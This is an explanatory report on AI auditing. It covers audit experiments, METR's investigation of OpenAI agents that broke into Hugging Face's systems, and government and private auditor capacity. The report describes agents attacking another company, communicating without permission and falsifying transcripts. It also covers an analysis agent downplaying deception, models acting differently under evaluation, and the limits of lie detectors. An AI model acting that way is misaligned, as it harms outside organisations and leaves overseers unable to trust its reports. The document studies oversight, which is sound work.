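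Without Local Law 144, vendors could still have called their products fair, and outsiders would have had much less data to challenge them with. At least one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York because of the law. There is also little sign that the city's audits displaced federal enforcement, since federal agencies retreated from these cases on the president's orders.

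## What an AI auditor can find with limited access, data, computing power and time

New York's auditors judge hiring software by the people it selects, so they need applicants' data but seldom have to look inside the program. Auditors of large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, often ask harder questions, such as whether a model deceives its users. They may lack the company's permission to look inside the model, or enough test data, computing power or time. In a 2026 experiment, researchers measured how much access, data and computing power help auditors. An outside investigation of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives some idea of what happens when auditors are also short of time.

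### What each resource buys

An auditor's basic method is to send a model questions, read the replies and compare them with a standard. An auditor may also study the developer's records, interview its staff and examine the calculations inside the model.

How much an auditor can find depends on access to the model. With the least access, the auditor sees only the model's replies. With more, the auditor also sees the probability the model assigned to each word. With the most, the auditor can also examine the long lists of numbers produced by the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between the question and the reply. These numbers can contain information that never appears in the reply.

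Data means how many questions the auditor can ask and how many past replies are available to study. More computing power lets the auditor run more tests and analyse the results with larger programs, and more time allows for following up anything odd.

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. They found that auditors' access to information and resources significantly influenced how they designed their audits. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. The review also cites research in which 57% of measures for responsible AI tested the model and only 3% tested the full system. An auditor who tests only the model, even with complete access to it, can miss faults that arise when the model works with other software.

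### An experiment with three simulated audits

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors by training small neural networks, which they call probes, to produce a verdict from whatever the auditor can see. They varied the level of access, the number of queries and the size of the probe, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They trained probes 64 times for each combination and tested them on cases whose answers they already knew.

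The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For example, a model that approves 60% of men and 50% of women has a gap of 10 percentage points. The researchers built 1,650 small models with a wide range of gaps, and the detector could use 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large detector, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger detector cut it by 2 to 10 points, but access to the model's internal workings cut it by only 1 to 3.

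Access helped so little because a fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, and the auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them. An auditor could even skip the trained detector and count approvals in each group. If a model approves about half of each group, 100 queries split evenly between the groups estimate the gap with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 10,000 queries. An underfunded fairness audit is therefore imprecise, but the auditor can calculate how imprecise and report it.

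### Catching a developer who swaps the answers

In the second task, the detector had to identify cheating by the developer. The auditor sent an input to one of 1,500 small models, and the developer returned either the model's real response or the model's response to a different input. To make the cheating hard to detect, the researchers chose a substitute input that was close to the original but for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

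The detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given only the model's answers, the detector scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw confidence score raised the result by 0.08 on average, and adding its three hidden layers raised it by another 0.11. The resulting average was only about 0.69, though this includes detectors trained on a single query per model, which did little better than chance. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference, and a larger detector rarely helped.

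For this kind of fraud, no budget could make up for a lack of access. Gujarat's re-checkers avoided the problem by taking their own measurements at the chimneys, but an auditor who can reach a model only through its developer cannot measure it independently.

The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs by a cruder method, the model's confidence was so low that the raw score alone allowed near-perfect detection. A more determined developer might fake the hidden layers too. The researchers expect this to be harder than faking an answer, but they did not test it.

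### Detecting lies

The third task used four real language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took existing conversations in which a user asked whether a simple statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. The model had instructions, hidden from the user, either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model instructed to deceive gave a wrong answer about a statement it normally got right. The detector received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

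The table gives the average scores of the largest detectors. The brackets show a rough conversion of each score into the percentage of lies a detector would catch if it also wrongly flagged 5% of honest replies. The conversion assumes that the detector's ratings of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of equal width.

| What the detector receives | Trained on 100 conversations | Trained on 3,000 conversations |
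|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 0.70 (18%) | 0.86 (46%) |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 (21%) | 0.90 (58%) |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the reply | 0.92 (65%) | 0.98 (90%) |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 (71%) | 0.99 (97%) |

On average, letting a detector see one hidden layer raised its score more than giving it thirty times as many conversations. Deeper layers added little, and so did more computing power. With 3,000 conversations, a detector 25 times larger scored at most 0.035 higher. The benefit of access varied between models. Using only the replies, a smaller detector scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access based on tests of one model could be wrong for another.

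Looking inside these models also required little computing power. Extracting the internal numbers for about 20,800 conversations took 2.4 hours of processor time on high-end graphics chips. All four models are open, so anyone can download and examine them. With a closed model, the main obstacle to this kind of audit is getting permission, which companies are reluctant to give because they want to protect trade secrets and private information.

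Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain, so that a company that refuses access offers more data or computing power instead. In their results, the extra data or computing power makes up for the missing access well in tests for fairness, partly in tests for lies and not at all in tests for swapped answers.

### Lies of a kind the auditor has not seen

The researchers then tried the same detectors on three other kinds of lies. In one, the model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In another, it chose a different answer to such a question than it normally did. In the third, it misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the changed answers, they did no better than chance for two of the three models tested.

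More training data usually made the detectors slightly worse at spotting unfamiliar lies, and more access did the same for some kinds of lie. The researchers attribute this to the detectors having learned features specific to one kind of lie. This is plausible, because the models in the original conversations had been instructed to deceive, and following that instruction may leave traces that other lies do not.

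By the same rough conversion, a score of 0.67 means catching about 15% of lies. Suppose 20% of a model's replies are lies of an unfamiliar kind, and the auditor expects to catch 97% of them, as in the original test. When the detector passes a reply as honest, the auditor will estimate about a 1% chance that it is a lie, when the true chance is about 18%. The auditor gets false assurance despite having plenty of data and complete access. Spending more on the same kind of training would not fix this, but spending on collecting other kinds of lies might.

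The exact scores are less trustworthy than the differences between the three tasks. The models in the first two tasks had fewer than 1,000 parameters and the largest detectors had at least 100,000, whereas a real auditor's tools are far smaller than the model being audited. The detectors were also trained using labels showing which responses were false, which real auditors seldom have. A better method, however, might find more with the same resources. The broad pattern makes sense because a fairness gap shows up in the outputs, while a swapped answer may leave a trace only inside the model.

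In a 2025 exercise, which Goyal and colleagues cite, Marks and other researchers asked teams to find a hidden objective in a language model. This was closer to a real audit because the teams had to discover what was wrong. A team with the model's training data and its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, found the objective. The team that could only send questions and read the replies did not, so a clean report from that team would have been false. One exercise with one hidden objective is not enough to estimate a detection probability. It also doesn't show how much the weights helped compared with the training data, which the 2026 experiment did not test.

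Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence, whatever the auditor's budget. Goyal and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated.

### Three researchers and six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI let outside researchers study what its agents had done. Two staff members of METR, a research institute that tests AI models, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the results.

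The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they asked how it had put the data together and pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

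Staff time was much scarcer than computing power. The credits alone were worth about as much as some estimates of the cost of a whole AI audit. But if the three had worked eight-hour days at OpenAI and done nothing but read transcripts, they would have had less than seven minutes for each one, and each was extremely long. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable".

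Most of this analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary with the same title as the full report, estimates that the model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that the behaviour it was describing was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, which the investigators had asked to review the case, suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators found no evidence that either agent had done this deliberately.

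Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, explain why adding more agents may not solve this. An AI auditor that shares a model family with the system it checks tends to miss the same faults. If ρ is the correlation between the misses of any two auditors, n auditors are worth only this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more auditors can never bring the equivalent above two. This value of ρ is illustrative and was not measured on OpenAI's models. A person who repeats a check does not share the model's faults in this way, although both may struggle with the same difficult cases. Extra staff time would therefore have helped the investigation more than extra computing credits.

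### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, how they worked together and what reasons they gave. According to Greenblatt, these left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and that its own systems remained compromised after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

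Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators also could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access too. Without access, the investigators could not change the model's instructions or task to see whether it misbehaved again. The METR team could read the reasons the agents wrote down, but could not test on the main model whether those reasons explained its behaviour.

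OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each cut. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Readers can therefore at least be confident that OpenAI did not silently overrule the investigators on an important point.

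METR still faces some pressure because it depends on good relations with AI companies. It admits in a footnote that it was worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

### What the investigation could establish

The report is most convincing about what happened. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The counts are approximate and the data was missing some activity, but a much longer investigation would be unlikely to show that the agents had done nothing wrong.

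Its reassuring findings are weaker. Greenblatt reports, based on a search of the transcripts, that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The value of this clean report depends on how many cases of deception the search would have caught. AI agents did much of the analysis, and one of them had already played down a deceptive act. The transcripts were also not wholly reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. The investigators saw only minor falsifications that were easy to notice, but those were also the ones they were most likely to find.

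The Hugging Face investigation could reveal little about why the agents were disposed to behave this way, so it was only a start on the kind of inquiry METR had called for shortly after OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training and working conditions had produced them, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

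METR's brief inspection was still much better than none. Goyal and colleagues explain that California's AI safety law, which defines reportable incidents narrowly, did not require the breach to be reported. They call METR's work the only external investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But without METR's report, the public would have depended much more heavily on OpenAI's own account. The investigators' complaints about gaps in the data also led OpenAI to hand over more of it during the inspection.

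### Whether the limits reached readers

A reader could easily trust METR's investigation on questions it never examined. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. But METR and OpenAI published their reports on the same day, and OpenAI said the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, so a reader might think METR had confirmed OpenAI's account. OpenAI did not hide METR's narrower purpose, since its report describes the work as an assessment of the models' behaviour.

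METR's opening summary includes a section on the limits, but they were less prominent in the news. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) opens by attributing the findings to "an independent review" and gives the numbers of agents and messages, but its first paragraphs do not mention the seven questions or the redactions. It also says that the 700 agents attacked over six days. In METR's account, the attack started on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents stopped running on the 12th, so the newspaper may have confused the attack with the longer period of activity that METR studied.

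Fortune gave its readers more warning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, promised in the headline to cover what OpenAI "still hasn't disclosed". This told readers that the company's account was incomplete, but not that the outside investigators were limited too. Two articles are too few to judge the coverage as a whole, and we can't tell from them what readers came to believe. But lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out the limits, since Goyal and colleagues covered the three researchers, six days, seven questions, unavailable model and redactions in two sentences.

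## Government AI bodies and the resources they have

The investigators who studied OpenAI's agents were private researchers working at the company's invitation. Governments also examine frontier AI models (the most capable ones), mainly through the European Commission's AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European office has strong legal powers but had apparently not used them to test a model by early November 2026. The British and American bodies test models but cannot force companies to cooperate.

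### Money and staff

AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026. In October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spreads that over three years, the budget will rise by about 60%.

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, as estimated in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

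A bill in Congress would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told lawmakers that the centre struggles to recruit because the experts it wants can earn much more at private companies.

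The European AI Office is much larger, but most of its people do other work. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff. Just over 40 worked in the AI safety unit, which oversees the most advanced models, and most of those had technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Later counts of the unit are slightly lower. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, gives 37. In July, WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people, but this may be another count of the same unit.

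The EU AI Office's AI safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The office has well over 100 responsibilities, and early on it hired 27 technology specialists in two recruitment rounds, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more enforcement posts for 2027, if the budget allows. They include posts for lawyers, paralegals and administrators as well as people who can test models. The first contract lasts only one year, though the Commission can extend it to six years.

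### Access by right and by consent

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company that refuses to provide information or model access risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Before August, European officials depended on companies' offers, such as Anthropic's offer to let the EU's cybersecurity agency use its Mythos model.

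AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and neither AI companies nor the federal government have to act on CAISI's findings. Both bodies rely on companies for access and have been given a good deal of it. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that these agreements cover testing before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Developers often reduced or removed a model's safeguards first, so that evaluators could see what it might do for someone who got around them. AISI also tests the most powerful models before release.

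The European office is the only one of the three bodies that can compel access, but it may find early testing harder. In October 2026 a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the AI Act's rules to a model in testing unless the model escaped and affected the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the official's interpretation holds, the office will usually have to wait until the public is already using a model before it can compel access. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, so even the exception for escaped models could be challenged in court.

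| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Part of the Commission's budget | About £66 million, before the extra £120 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 140, about 40 of them in AI safety | More than three times CAISI's | Less than a third of AISI's |
| Can compel access | Yes, since August 2026 | No | No |
| Known testing | None announced under the new powers | Models include GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
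| Tests before release | Apparently not under the AI Act | Yes | Yes, for some models |
| Results | None yet | At least partly public, through developers | Not public since June 2026 |

### What the European office has done so far

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent companies formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests asked about security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions. If their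 answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists that companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

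Her staff were still analysing the replies to the August requests, and she described investigations as a possible next step. Punto Informatico had already called the requests an investigation, which seems premature. By early November, the office had apparently not evaluated a model under its new powers or fined anyone for how they managed a model's risks. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to advise on embedded evaluations, so the office may still be working out how to do these evaluations.

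Three months is too short to call this a failure, but Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early enforcement, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). So far Brussels has relied on what companies tell it, much as nuclear inspectors in Iraq relied on declarations. Written questions are a poor way to discover incidents that a company has not noticed. Someone who hears that Brussels can demand access to frontier models could easily assume that it has inspected some.

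### Clean reports without certificates

None of the three bodies appears to certify any model as safe. The European Commission lists the AI Office's powers as evaluating models, requesting information and imposing sanctions. The agreements that Edwards describes provide for testing and research at CAISI, but not approval. When these bodies find no fault, they therefore usually publish nothing, and people can interpret that silence only if they know what the body tested and whether it would have published a fault.

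In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI, the US government's AI-testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally. In November it still wasn't publishing, had no permanent director, and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's ties to the White House had become closer, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down the findings.

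CAISI may have good reasons for secrecy, since publishing a weakness could help an attacker. But an outsider who sees no report on a new model cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing, found something alarming or never tested it, so the lack of a report should not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

Some findings by Britain's AISI reach the public through the system cards that developers usually publish when they release a model, describing how they tested it. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI. Neither card lists any found by CAISI, which might mean that CAISI found none, that its findings were secret or that the companies left them out.

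A list of faults is much more useful than a bare statement that a government institute has tested the model. But the developer writes the card and may want customers to notice AISI's testing. The number of faults listed also does not show how many AISI missed.

Companies can also cite things that sound like test results but are not. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives them a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing commits a company to managing risks, but no official has to test its models first. Agents from two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The US government delayed GPT-5.6 and then approved it. That approval might reassure a customer, but Transformer found that CAISI had been only peripherally involved in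 the decision.

### How many models a small team can check

Staffing limits what a testing body can find, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 30 evaluators work in teams of six, and each evaluation takes four weeks of a 48-week working year, the five teams can complete 60 evaluations a year. Testing 40 models once for each of the four main dangers that the Commission has singled out (chemical, biological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and mass manipulation) would require 160 evaluations, and the teams can complete only 37.5% of them. If each evaluation has a 60% chance of finding a serious fault in its area, and faults are spread evenly, the evaluators find 22.5% of all serious faults.

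If a model has a 20% chance of containing such a fault, a reader who assumes that the 60% detection rate applies to every model gets about seven percentage points of false assurance from a clean report. This happens even though each evaluation is fairly good.

Real figures exist for only some of these inputs. The table replaces the invented ones where it can and keeps 60% detection throughout.

| Assumptions | Evaluations a year | Coverage | Serious faults found |
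|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 30 evaluators, 40 models | 60 | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| EU safety unit, if all 36 staff tested models | 72 | 45% | 27% |
| EU safety unit, if 24 of the 36 tested models | 48 | 30% | 18% |
| CAISI, at 40 evaluations in two and a half years | 16 | 10% | 6% |
| Illustration with only 10 models | 60, of which 40 needed | 100% | 60% |

The CAISI row gives the most realistic picture of output because it is based on evaluations the centre has completed, though those may have been much larger or smaller than the ones in the illustration. If the centre had spent its whole budget on them, each would have cost about $625,000. METR's six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits alone, so CAISI could not do many more evaluations of that kind without more money.

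The number of models matters as much as the number of evaluators. Touzet advised the Commission to focus on the few companies developing the most capable models. A workplace inspectorate responsible for 12 million sites cannot come close to inspecting them all, but an AI institute with a few dozen people might achieve full coverage if it could limit itself to ten models.

The 60% detection rate is probably the weakest input, because it is invented and none of the three bodies is known to have published a measured one. In the experiment with simulated auditors, detectors with full access caught only about 15% of lies of an unfamiliar kind. At that rate, the 30 evaluators would find 5.6% of serious faults across 40 models, and only 15% even if they covered all 40. In that case, hiring more people to run the same tests would help much less than developing better tests.

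### What nine other industries suggest

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked what staff, expertise and access a public body needs to audit advanced AI. They compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, all but one American. The regimes included aircraft certification, approval of medical software, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants and audits of company accounts. For each regime, they scored conditions such as how uncertain and severe the risks are, how sensitive the information is, how much it costs to check a company's claims and how concentrated the market is. They then examined whether public bodies or private auditors designed the audits, collected the evidence and judged it.

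Public bodies did more of the auditing where these scores were high. In aviation, they are heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under the supervision of a public body. Stein and colleagues concluded that governments should run the most safety-critical AI tests themselves, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could run simpler tests and audit companies' management and security, under public supervision. They also wanted public bodies to have extensive access to models and facilities, and thought that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees for auditing.

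Europe and the United States both fall well short of that. If all 40 new European recruits joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, but the Commission plans to share them with another unit. CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing. Obernolte's $100 million would pay for several hundred. AISI's budget comes closer, but like CAISI, AISI lacks the guaranteed access that the study recommends.

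Expertise is harder to compare. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making models behave as people intend. Matthieu Delescluse, who has run the European safety unit since January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. He may still be a good choice to run an enforcement unit if enough of his staff know how to test models.

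The study is weaker evidence about staff numbers than about who should do which audits. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked well. They assumed that an audit works better when the auditor suits the industry, and called their capacity estimates rough. A nuclear regulator may have a large staff because the work needs many people, or only because the regulator has had decades to grow. The study appeared in 2024, before AI agents had broken out of tests and into other companies' systems, so it may underestimate the work involved.

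### Whether small institutes help or delay stronger law

The best argument for small institutes is that they find faults. In one published example, AISI found vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. The companies were already testing these models themselves, so AISI added something even if it missed a great deal. Transformer reports that AISI routinely finds weaknesses that other government agencies overlook. British regulators and the country's cyber security centre also use its findings.

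A small body can also deter companies if the penalties are large enough. Under the AI Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. A 10% chance of that fine would cost it €60 million on average, far more than the roughly $200 a year that an American employer can expect to pay in safety fines. But this works only if companies believe the Commission will use its powers, and President Trump has threatened Europe over its fines on American technology companies.

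Critics can argue that an institute without powers makes stronger law less likely, because a government can point to it when people demand action. The Mint article shows how this could happen, as its headline calls AISI the "watchdog" that America's technology leaders say they want, although AISI cannot order a company to do anything. OpenAI has lobbied the US government to preserve CAISI and give it more money. It may value the centre's expertise, prefer voluntary testing to rules it would have to obey, or both.

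There is little sign so far that these institutes have displaced stronger law. Europe set up its AI Office to enforce a binding law. Britain fits the critics' account better, with the best-funded institute and no power to compel access, but governments can fail to legislate for many reasons. In the United States, the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6 even though CAISI existed. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. It had already silenced its own testers by then, so reassuring reports from them were probably not why it held back.

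## Private auditors of frontier AI companies and who pays them

Private organisations, most of them small nonprofits such as METR, do much of the outside checking of American AI companies. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the heads of leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their firms, and lawmakers began to write rules for auditors. Illinois passed the first state law requiring audits of frontier developers, though the audits do not start until 2028. In nearly all the arrangements made or proposed in 2026, the AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.

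### Small auditors and large companies

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The two amounts are not directly comparable, because donors may spread their commitments over several years. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million.

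In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits. By then it had raised $7.5 million and was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

The leading AI companies have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would count a developer as "very large" only if it had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $9 million a day. METR's $71 million would cover about eight days at that rate. An auditor does not need to match its client's spending, but the gap means a company can easily replace an auditor that would struggle without its business.

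Some evaluators avoid fees. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies, whom Brundage described as wanting "more accountability". Employees' personal donations create a weaker tie than a fee from their employer, though a sceptic could still object to them.

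### California's voluntary audits

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on auditors. The first, SB 813, gives official status to "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), private auditors that the state judges competent to assess the risks of AI systems. By January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for awarding the status and procedures for suspending or ending it.

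Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). A company that wants one chooses its own and may pay market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding change that affects its independence. The law does not require anyone to publish audit findings.

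An earlier version of SB 813 gave developers much more legal protection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured somebody, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Lawmakers removed that presumption. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The clause covers any audit, whatever it found, so a developer could cite one that it had failed, and its opponents could then cite the faults the audit found.

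The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that state law requires for AI systems. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in evidence or access. People who rely on the audit need this information, but according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the company is the only party the auditor must give the report to.

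Auditors must also display their registration number in their advertising. The disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement by California goes on the agency's website, so a customer may see the number but not the disclaimer.

The agency can investigate complaints about auditors and remove them from the registry, but complaints were a poor way to find violations of New York City's hiring software law. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from some of the law's rules, and their own licensing board investigates them.

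Lawmakers also weakened the rules on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier draft banned this within 12 months of an audit. The final law bans individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes for an offer afterwards still has a reason to be lenient.

Running the registry may be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. The agency can recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 50 auditors split $5 million, each would owe $100,000 a year, which a small nonprofit might struggle to pay.

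### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, covers frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state authorities also get the redacted copy.

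Illinois does not license the auditors or provide for anyone to re-check their work. The act's fines apply to developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

The audit's scope is a more serious limitation. Auditors check whether a company has met the act's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. The act lists the subjects the framework must cover, but the company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company can therefore pass by setting lax thresholds and keeping to them, much as DNA laboratories could pass under a vague standard.

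The act does not require auditors to test the models, which readers may not notice. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide for developers, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the new checks "safety audits of frontier AI models". Someone who took that phrase literally would expect the auditors to test the models.

Passing an audit gives a company no formal legal protection, because the act does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. The company could still show a court a clean audit as evidence that it had been careful.

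### The federal bill

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wants more money for the government's AI-testing centre, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan and others. It had not become law by late November, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

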